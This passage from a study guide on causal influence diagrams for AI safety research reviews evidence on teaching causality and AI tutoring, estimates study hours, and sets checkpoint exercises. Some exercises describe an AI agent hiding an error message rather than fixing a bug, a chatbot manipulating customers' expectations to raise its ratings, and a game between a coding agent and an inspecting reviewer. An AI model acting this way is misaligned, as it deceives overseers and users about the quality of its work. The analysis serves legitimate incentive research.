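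Students were good at seeing which variables were connected but worse at seeing which way the arrows pointed, and they had trouble telling a collider (A → B ← C) from a chain or a fork. The study was a pilot with no comparison group, and the students could talk to each other. They were also inferring the graph from independence, whereas the second fluency task is to infer independence from the graph. The same weakness would still matter in both tasks, because a reader who ignores arrowheads will get every collider wrong.

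The umbrella problem shows how much expected utility this mistake can lose. A forecast that was right 80% of the time raised the agent's expected utility from 70 to 75.6. Suppose that the errors come from a fault that reverses the forecast and is independent of the weather. Knowing whether the fault has occurred still helps an agent that sees the forecast, because the forecast is a collider on the path fault → forecast ← weather, and observing it opens the path. An agent that sees both the forecast and the fault can work out the weather exactly. Its expected utility is then 91, so knowing about the fault is worth 15.4. If the agent couldn't see the forecast, knowing about the fault would be worth nothing.

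Forney and Mueller have an exercise on the same point that may suit people who think in terms of regressions. An athlete's performance X and negotiating skill Y are independent, and salary is Z = 2X + Y + noise, where X, Y and the noise are standard normal. The task is to find the coefficients of a regression that predicts Y.

With X as the only input, its coefficient is about zero. With X and Z as inputs, the model can compute Z − 2X, which is Y plus noise. Since Y and the noise have equal variance, the best guess of Y is half of that, or −X + 0.5Z. Forney and Mueller's code produces almost exactly these coefficients. Among athletes on the same salary, the better performers probably negotiated less well, even though better athletes aren't worse negotiators in general. Predicting the coefficients before running the code takes a few minutes and is a good test of whether a learner understands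 colliders.

Following a diagram is also a different skill from drawing one. *Enhancing Economic Literacy through Causal Diagrams* (2025) describes a classroom study with three activities. Ten economics students took part in all three, and all ten got better at identifying the direction of arrows from the first activity to the second. But several couldn't redraw a diagram in the third activity even though they had seen the solution in the second. With so few students and no comparison group, the study is weak evidence, but its test is easy to copy. A reader who thinks they understand the grade predictor can close the page and try to draw its diagram.

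After almost a decade of teaching causal reasoning to hundreds of students, Scheines and colleagues thought the hardest part was turning a messy situation into a sensible set of variables. They left this problem out of their experiments by giving students the variables. Most textbook exercises also supply the variables, and the books barely teach what may be the hardest skill. This is a serious gap for incentive analysis, where the first fluency task is to draw a diagram from a written description.

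That judgement is based on teachers' experience, as is most of what people have written about teaching causality. Forney and Mueller report that students treat graph exercises as puzzles and enjoy them more than probability calculations, but struggle with hidden variables unless the teacher shows them in the graph while explaining how they make observing a variable different from intervening on it. They call this evidence anecdotal. *Credible causal inference beyond toy models* (2024) describes a growing consensus that causal diagrams are very helpful for teaching, but this is also opinion.

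### Learning with AI

Students generally do well with an AI model that has been set up as a tutor. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an entrance test for graduate schools. The 2,383 participants spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, then took a new test straight afterwards. Those with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, which is one or two extra correct answers out of 27. They did about as well as those with a human tutor, and the 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.2 points in the humans' favour to 1.0 in the AI's. Handshake AI, the company behind the study, recruited the students through its own platform.

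Two trials in British schools had encouraging results for AI tutoring. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), pupils with access to an AI science tutor scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than pupils who revised as usual, although 31% of those who took the first test missed the second. The LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025) found in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* that 165 pupils did at least as well with an AI maths tutor as with human tutors. Human tutors supervised that AI and could edit every message, but they left 76% unchanged or nearly so.

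Results with ordinary chatbots are more mixed. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use ChatGPT scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. A week later the difference was 0.21, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19.

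In three other trials, people did worse after losing access to the AI:

- Bastani and colleagues (2025) let high-school students use GPT-4 while practising maths, in a trial with about 1,000 participants. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), their practice results were 48% better than those of students without it, but their results in an exam without AI were 17% worse.
- Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave adults about ten minutes of fraction problems, with or without an AI assistant, then three more problems without it. In the better-designed of two such experiments, with 585 people in the final sample, those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the last three problems and the others solved 77%.
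- Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 software developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 17% lower on a later test without it, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations, according to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026). They didn't finish the learning task significantly faster either.

The trial by Shen and Tamkin is the most relevant to a machine learning researcher because it involved technically trained adults learning a technical tool, though it's also the smallest of the three. The fractions experiment is less relevant because its participants could already do fractions, their pay didn't depend on their answers, and the assistant had the solution to every problem in advance. Someone who has chosen to learn causal games has much more reason to keep trying than they did.

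How people use the assistant probably explains much of the disagreement between trials. In the fractions experiment, 61% of the people with an assistant said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had an assistant. Similarly, Contractor and Reyes found that students who had used ChatGPT to explain things were still ahead of the control group on the test a week later. Students who had it write their essays were not, but there were very few of them.

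Those people chose how to use the assistant, so the ones who asked for answers may already have been less interested in learning. Contractor and Reyes review better evidence from six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners away from having the AI do the work. In four of them, this raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written guidance led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results.

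In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had been allowed to use AI estimated its benefit fairly accurately. On average, they thought it had raised their scores on the later test by 3 percentage points, and the measured gain was 4. Students who hadn't been allowed to use it greatly overestimated the benefit, expecting a gain of about 25 points.

### Which of the five tasks an assistant can do

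Published tests of AI models go out of date quickly. *CausalBN-Bench* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 19 language models could work out causal links between variables, often from little more than the variables' names. The models handled chains well and struggled with colliders, much like the students above. But the newest model tested was GPT-4 Turbo, and current models are far better at mathematics and code. Recovering a large network from names is also a different task from analysing a small existing diagram.

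For a diagram the size of the grade predictor, a current assistant should be able to do most of the calculation. It can also write a program that does it, and the short programs in the previous section give the researcher a way to check. The division of labour looks roughly like this:

| Task | What an assistant can do | What still needs the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a CID from a description | Propose a first diagram | Choosing the variables, and checking every arrow and missing arrow against the real system |
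| Decide d-separation questions | Answer them and check the answers in code | Very little |
| Apply a graphical criterion | Run the four incentive tests and list the paths | Saying what the result means for the system |
| Turn a diagram into a game and solve it | Write out the payoffs and find the equilibria | Deciding who the players are, what they know and which equilibrium is plausible |
| Check with numbers and name the assumption | Write the code and list the assumptions | Judging which assumption is most likely to be false |

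Suppose a company trains a support chatbot on customers' ratings. The project's documents say that the chatbot sees a question and writes an answer, which the customer then rates. Given only that, an AI assistant might reasonably draw a causal diagram with nodes for the question, the answer and the rating. In that diagram, unsurprisingly, the rating is the only thing outside the chatbot that it has an instrumental control incentive on.

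But suppose customers rate an answer by how far it beats their expectations, and the answer can change those expectations. A plain answer has quality 6 and leaves expectations at 5, so it gets a rating of 1. An answer that begins by warning that it may not help has quality 5 but lowers expectations to 3, so it gets 2. The chatbot gets the higher rating by giving the worse answer with the warning. If expectations had stayed at 5, that answer would have got 0, so the chatbot has an instrumental control incentive on the customer's expectations.

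With the right numbers, the three-node diagram gives the same best policy. But it has no node for expectations, so no test on it can reveal that incentive. An assistant asked what is missing may well suggest that node, but it will probably suggest several others too. Deciding which of them belong in the diagram requires knowing how these customers give ratings.

It's still worth learning to trace paths in a causal graph by hand, even though a program can do it. Someone who can see which paths an extra arrow would open can tell which missing arrows would change the answer, and can check those first. But a researcher who has found a few mixed equilibria by hand loses little by leaving the rest to Gambit or an assistant.

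### Using an assistant without losing the practice

The trials suggest a fairly simple routine, though nobody seems to have tested it on this material:

1. Draw the diagram and write down an answer for every variable before opening the assistant.
2. Ask for hints. A request to point out the first mistake leaves the learner to correct it.
3. Ask for new problems, since the tutorials have so few, and check the answers with code. In Northcutt and colleagues' study, students disputed about 11% of the answers to maths practice problems from the tutor with the most disputes, GPT-5.4 mini. Not all of those answers were wrong, but a beginner can't easily tell.
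4. Ask the assistant to attack the finished diagram by naming variables it leaves out and saying which result each would change.
5. About a week later, do a fresh problem with no help at all.

An instruction like this one covers the second and third steps:

> Describe, in one paragraph, an AI training setup with five to seven variables. Don't draw the diagram. I'll reply with my own diagram and a table of incentives. Tell me only which entry to look at again. Don't correct it until I've tried twice.

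The assistant's description will usually mention every variable that matters and few that don't, which makes the exercise easier than real work. In a harder version, the learner draws a diagram from the methods section of a recent paper on training language models before asking the assistant to draw one. Where the two diagrams differ, the learner has to go back to the paper to find out which is right.

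## How many hours does each path take?

A researcher who starts with the alignment tutorials can probably analyse a single agent's incentives after 20 to 40 hours. Reading selected textbook chapters first takes about twice as long, courses take nearly five times as long, and reading the long books in full takes nearly nine times as long. These figures come from page counts, stated course hours and guesses about practice time, because nobody seems to have timed a learner on any of these paths.

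### Reading speed

Champlain College's *Course Workload Considerations* includes a table of reading rates from Rice University. For dense textbook pages full of new concepts, the table lists 10 pages an hour (130 words a minute) for a student who only wants to understand the text and 5 pages an hour (65 words a minute) for one who also works on problems. The estimates below use these as the fast and slow rates.

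Other universities' figures are similar. The University of Illinois' *Student Workload Calculator* suggests 6 pages an hour for complex material. Boise State University's *Calculating the Total Estimated Reading Time* suggests 100 words a minute for very challenging texts, or 8 dense pages an hour.

Little evidence supports any of these rates. Anthrolens' *Course Workload Estimator tool* (2016) quotes the creators of Rice's tool as saying there is "very little research" on how long common academic tasks take. Rutgers' *Course Workload Estimator* reports that Rice's creators also think their rate for reading with problems probably understates the time. The rates are for college students, and a machine learning researcher may well be faster on probability but no faster on proofs.

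### The arithmetic

Stated course hours are no more reliable. Jackson and colleagues' game theory course is now listed at 20 hours, but the 2014 estimate was two to three times that. Stanford Online lists 67 hours for Koller's first course, which may also be too low. A reviewer of that course on Coursera quoted an estimate of 15 to 20 hours a week for the average Stanford student, which would be 105 to 140 hours at one module a week. Neal's *Causal Inference Course* has free video lectures and a book, and the 15 to 30 hours given for it below are a guess.

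The practice hours are also guesses. Single-agent practice includes 2 to 4 hours for d-separation questions, 1 to 2 hours for each of five diagrams, 3 to 6 hours for code, and 2 to 4 hours for checking one system with numbers. Multi-agent practice adds 2 to 4 hours for each of three games.

| Material | Amount | Fast (hours) | Slow (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Causality*, up to the bibliography | 428 pages | 42.8 | 85.6 |
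| Koller and Friedman, up to the bibliography | 1,170 pages | 117 | 234 |
| *Multiagent Systems*, whole | 504 pages | 50.4 | 100.8 |
| The *Primer*, up to the references | 126 pages | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| *Causality*, chapters 1, 3 and 7 | 140 pages | 14 | 28 |
| The *Primer*, sections recommended earlier | 46 pages | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Koller and Friedman, decision sections | 21 pages | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Two tutorial posts and *Agent Incentives* | About 10,750 words | 1.4 | 2.8 |
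| Cooperative AI appendix, all the textbook selections on games | 14,000 words | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| The same, without repeated and stochastic games | 7,600 words | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| *Multiagent Systems*, 5.1.3, 5.2 and 6.3 | About 30 pages | 3 | 6 |
| Koller and Milch (2001), and parts of *Reasoning about Causality in Games* | 19 pages | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Neal's course | Guess | 15 | 30 |
| Koller's first course | Stated hours | 67 | 140 |
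| Game theory course | Stated hours | 20 | 63 |
| Cooperative AI course | 8 weeks at 4.5 to 5.5 hours | 36 | 44 |
| Practice, one agent | Guess | 12 | 24 |
| Practice, several agents | Guess | 6 | 12 |

No path's own material covers all five tasks, so the totals include time for whatever is missing. Every path needs the tutorials and the practice. The selected-chapters path also needs the decision sections from Koller and Friedman and some reading on games with hidden information. For the tutorials-first path, the totals assume the learner gets stuck often enough to read all 46 pages of the *Primer* and all 21 pages on decisions.

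| Path | One agent, fast rate | Extra for several agents, fast rate |
|---|---|---|
| Long books | 42.8 + 117 + 1.4 + 12 = 173 | 50.4 + 1.9 + 6 = 58 |
| Selected chapters | 12.6 + 14 + 2.1 + 1.4 + 12 = 42 | 1.8 + 3 + 1.9 + 6 = 13 |
| Tutorials first | 1.4 + 4.6 + 2.1 + 12 = 20 | 1.0 + 3 + 1.9 + 6 = 12 |
| Courses | 15 + 67 + 1.4 + 12 = 95 | 20 + 36 + 1.9 + 6 = 64 |

### When each path reaches the five tasks

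The next table gives running totals of hours, each as a range from the fast rate to the slow one. On every path, the totals are for learners who finish the single-agent material before they start on games.

| Path | Tasks its own material teaches | Task 2: d-separation | Tasks 1, 3 and 5, for one agent | Task 4: games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long books | 2, 4, part of 1 | 55–110 | 173–346 | 231–463 |
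| Selected chapters | 2, part of 4 | 7–13 | 42–84 | 55–110 |
| Tutorials first | 1, 3, 5 | 5–9 | 20–40 | 32–64 |
| Courses | 2, most of 4, part of 1 | 17–34 | 95–197 | 159–320 |

Readers of the long books will most likely give up. Influence diagrams don't appear in Koller and Friedman until page 1,086, and readers need at least 160 hours to reach the first incentive diagram. At five hours a week, that takes more than seven months.

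Readers of the selected chapters are most likely to get stuck on chapters 3 and 7 of *Causality*, which total 100 pages and have no exercises. A reader who finishes them still won't have learned about utility nodes, and could easily complete the list feeling well prepared but unable to work out the value of an observation.

Learners who start with the tutorials can go wrong without noticing, because they have little to check their answers against. Pearl and others have put a sample of worked answers to the *Primer* online, but the full manual is only for instructors, and neither covers incentives. Learners who can't tell they are stuck also won't know when to open a textbook.

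Courses have deadlines and, in one case, a discussion group, so a learner is less likely to stray from the study plan. But none of them teaches the incentive criteria, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's course has fixed dates. Applications for the July 2026 course closed on 12 June. A learner can study its curriculum independently in 24 to 32 hours, but without the discussion group.

### How much depends on the rate

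Under these assumptions, the tutorials-first path takes less time than the selected chapters at any reading speed, because everything on its single-agent list is also on the selected-chapters list. The gap is 22 to 44 hours, so a learner who spent that long confused by *Agent Incentives* would have done just as well reading the chapters.

Most of the saving comes from the short list rather than the order. Someone who read the same 67 textbook pages before the tutorials would still need 20 to 40 hours. Starting with the tutorials has a modest advantage, because the learner may not need all 67 pages.

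Reading speed matters more in the comparison with courses. If the lower estimates of course hours are right, Neal's and Koller's courses take 82 hours together. The selected chapters, with the decision sections, come to 287 pages, so anyone who reads fewer than 3.5 pages an hour would finish the courses sooner. The courses would be faster than the tutorials-first path only for someone who reads less than one page an hour.

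A rate of 2.5 pages an hour may be realistic for the densest material. If all the reading went at that speed, with the slow figure for practice, the tutorials-first path for one agent would take 56 hours and the selected chapters would take 144. Practice time is a bigger uncertainty than reading speed for the tutorials-first path, since it makes up 60% of the total. Doubling the practice time would raise the estimate for that path to between 32 and 64 hours.

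### Different goals

| Goal | Long books | Selected chapters | Tutorials first | Courses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read papers about one agent | 161–322 | 28–56 | 6–12 | 83–173 |
| Analyse one agent | 173–346 | 42–84 | 20–40 | 95–197 |
| Analyse several agents | 231–463 | 55–110 | 32–64 | 159–320 |
| Prepare to prove theorems about one agent | 179–358 | 56–112 | 48–96 | 126–257 |

The figures for reading papers exclude practice and, on the two shorter paths, the decision sections. The tutorials-first path has its biggest time advantage for this goal. Someone who only wants to follow the argument of a safety paper can learn enough in a weekend or two.

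The tutorials-first path is still quicker when there are several agents, but it's safer to read the game theory sections before Hammond and colleagues' paper. A beginner who goes straight to the paper can find one equilibrium without suspecting that there are others.

The last row adds about 300 pages with proofs: chapters 1, 3 and 7 of *Causality*, chapters 3 and 23 of Koller and Friedman, and chapters 2 and 3 of Carey's thesis. The tutorials-first path is now only 8 to 16 hours faster, which is well within the error of the estimate. I'd call this a tie on time and choose the selected chapters, since a learner who needs all those pages gains little by putting them off. The long books also look less wasteful here, although they still take more than three times as long.

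These hours cover only preparation, and no one can predict how long a new theorem will take after that. *Agent Incentives* shows why the extra study is worthwhile. It describes an earlier attempt, by Nielsen and Jensen, to prove a complete criterion for value of information. Their test held fixed everything the agent observes, including the observation being tested. Taken literally, the test would make the school useless to the grade predictor, because a variable that is already known can't be connected to anything else.

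The second gap was that an open path shows that utility can depend on an observation, but not that the observation can raise expected utility. Suppose a coin determines whether the agent gets 1 for certain or an even chance of 0 or 2. Utility depends on the coin, but knowing how it landed doesn't help the agent. To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues therefore had to construct a model in which the observation does raise expected utility. Carey's 2024 thesis came closer to a complete criterion for diagrams with several decisions but didn't reach one, so there was still work for a newcomer to do.

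### Four weeks for one agent

This plan follows the tutorials-first path and takes 5 to 11 hours a week. A learner with less time can spread each week's work over two weeks. Each week, the learner reads the tutorial, then tries the checkpoint problem on paper and turns to the textbook if they get stuck.

| Week | Start with | If stuck | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Posts 2 and 4 of the blog sequence; d-separation in NetworkX | *Primer*, 1.4–2.4 | 5–10 |
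| 2 | *Agent Incentives*, up to value of information; code for that test | Koller and Friedman's decision sections, or Poole and Mackworth | 5–10 |
| 3 | The rest of *Agent Incentives* | *Primer*, 3.1–3.2, 3.5 and 4.1–4.3.1 | 5–9 |
| 4 | Code for the other tests; a system from the learner's own work | Whichever pages cover the mistake | 6–11 |

**Week 1 checkpoint.** A model writes code. The task's difficulty affects the code's quality, and quality affects a reviewer's rating. Quality and the strictness of the tests both affect whether the tests pass. Are difficulty and strictness independent if you know (a) nothing else, (b) that the tests passed, (c) both the code's quality and that the tests passed, or (d) only the rating?

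They are independent in every case except (b). The test result is a collider, so knowing it opens the path, and knowing the quality closes it again. Knowing the rating doesn't open the path, because the rating isn't a descendant of the test result.

In the week 2 checkpoint, a moderation system must keep or remove each post. One post in five is harmful, and users flag 90% of harmful posts and 20% of harmless ones. The system scores 1 for keeping a harmless post, −5 for keeping a harmful one and 0 for removing either. How much does seeing the flags raise the best expected score per post?

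Without flags, keeping every post gives 0.8 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so the system removes everything and gets 0. With flags, it keeps the unflagged posts and gets 0.64 − 0.02 × 5 = 0.54, so the flags are worth 0.54. The flags are worth nothing if the loss from a harmful post is below about 0.89, because the system then keeps everything, or above 32, because it then removes everything.

The week 3 checkpoint describes a news app's model that writes headlines and receives a reward for clicks. Its inputs are each article's topic and the server time.

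```
(Editor) → (Topic) → (Interest) → ◇ Clicks
              │                       ↑
              └──→ [Headline] ────────┤
                       ↑              └─→ (Trust)
(Region) ──→ (Clock) ──┘        Headline also affects Trust
```

In the diagram, the arrow to the reader's trust comes from the headline, not from the clicks. Which incentives does the diagram admit for the editor, the region and the reader's trust? What changes if readers' interests differ by region?

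The editor can have a response incentive and value of control, but no value of information, because the topic is already an input to the model. The region admits no incentive or value of any kind, because the clock is a useless observation and the minimal reduction deletes its arrow. Neither does trust, though the headline may well damage it as a side effect. Adding an arrow from region to interest makes the clock informative, and both the region and the clock then admit value of information, a response incentive and value of control.

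The week 4 checkpoint is an exercise about an agent that reads a bug report and either attempts a real fix, which works 70% of the time, or hides the error message and leaves the bug in place. The agent gets a reward of 1 if no error message appears afterwards. The reader draws the diagram, finds the instrumental control incentives and checks them with numbers.

The change affects the bug, the bug affects the message, and the message determines the reward. The change also affects the message directly. The graph therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on both the bug and the message. With these numbers, however, only the message has the incentive, because the agent hides the message to earn 1 instead of 0.7, and the state of the bug then makes no difference to its reward.

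Suppose a reviewer catches a hidden message with probability p and withholds the reward. Hiding the message then earns 1 − p on average, so the agent attempts a real fix only if p is above 0.3. This assumes the agent has no third option, such as persuading the reviewer.

### Two more weeks for several agents

Week 5 takes 6 to 12 hours. It covers the shorter selection from the Cooperative AI Foundation's appendix and the 30 pages of Shoham and Leyton-Brown that fill its gaps. The learner then solves the game of the gardener and the birds again, using only its payoffs.

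In the **week 5 checkpoint**, the reviewer becomes a second agent, who decides whether to inspect without knowing what the coding agent did. An inspection lowers the reviewer's payoff by 0.2 and always catches a hidden message. An uncaught hidden message lowers the reviewer's payoff by 1. Each cell gives the coding agent's payoff, then the reviewer's.

| | Inspect | Don't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt a real fix | 0.7, −0.2 | 0.7, 0 |
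| Hide the message | 0, −0.2 | 1, −1 |

No cell is an equilibrium. The reviewer must inspect 30% of the time to make the agent indifferent, and the agent must hide the message 20% of the time to make the reviewer indifferent. Their expected payoffs are 0.7 and −0.2.

Week 6 also takes 6 to 12 hours and covers Koller and Milch's paper and the chosen parts of *Reasoning about Causality in Games*.

**Week 6 checkpoint.** The company now makes the reviewer inspect every change. What does the coding agent do if it learned its policy before the new rule, and what does it do if it learns its policy under the rule?

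If the rule is post-policy, the agent still hides the message 20% of the time, gets caught when it does, and earns 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the rule is pre-policy, the agent always attempts a real fix and earns 0.7. The reviewer loses 0.2 either way. If the reviewer could commit in advance to inspecting 31% of changes, and make sure the agent knew this while learning its policy, the reviewer would get the same good behaviour and lose about 0.06.
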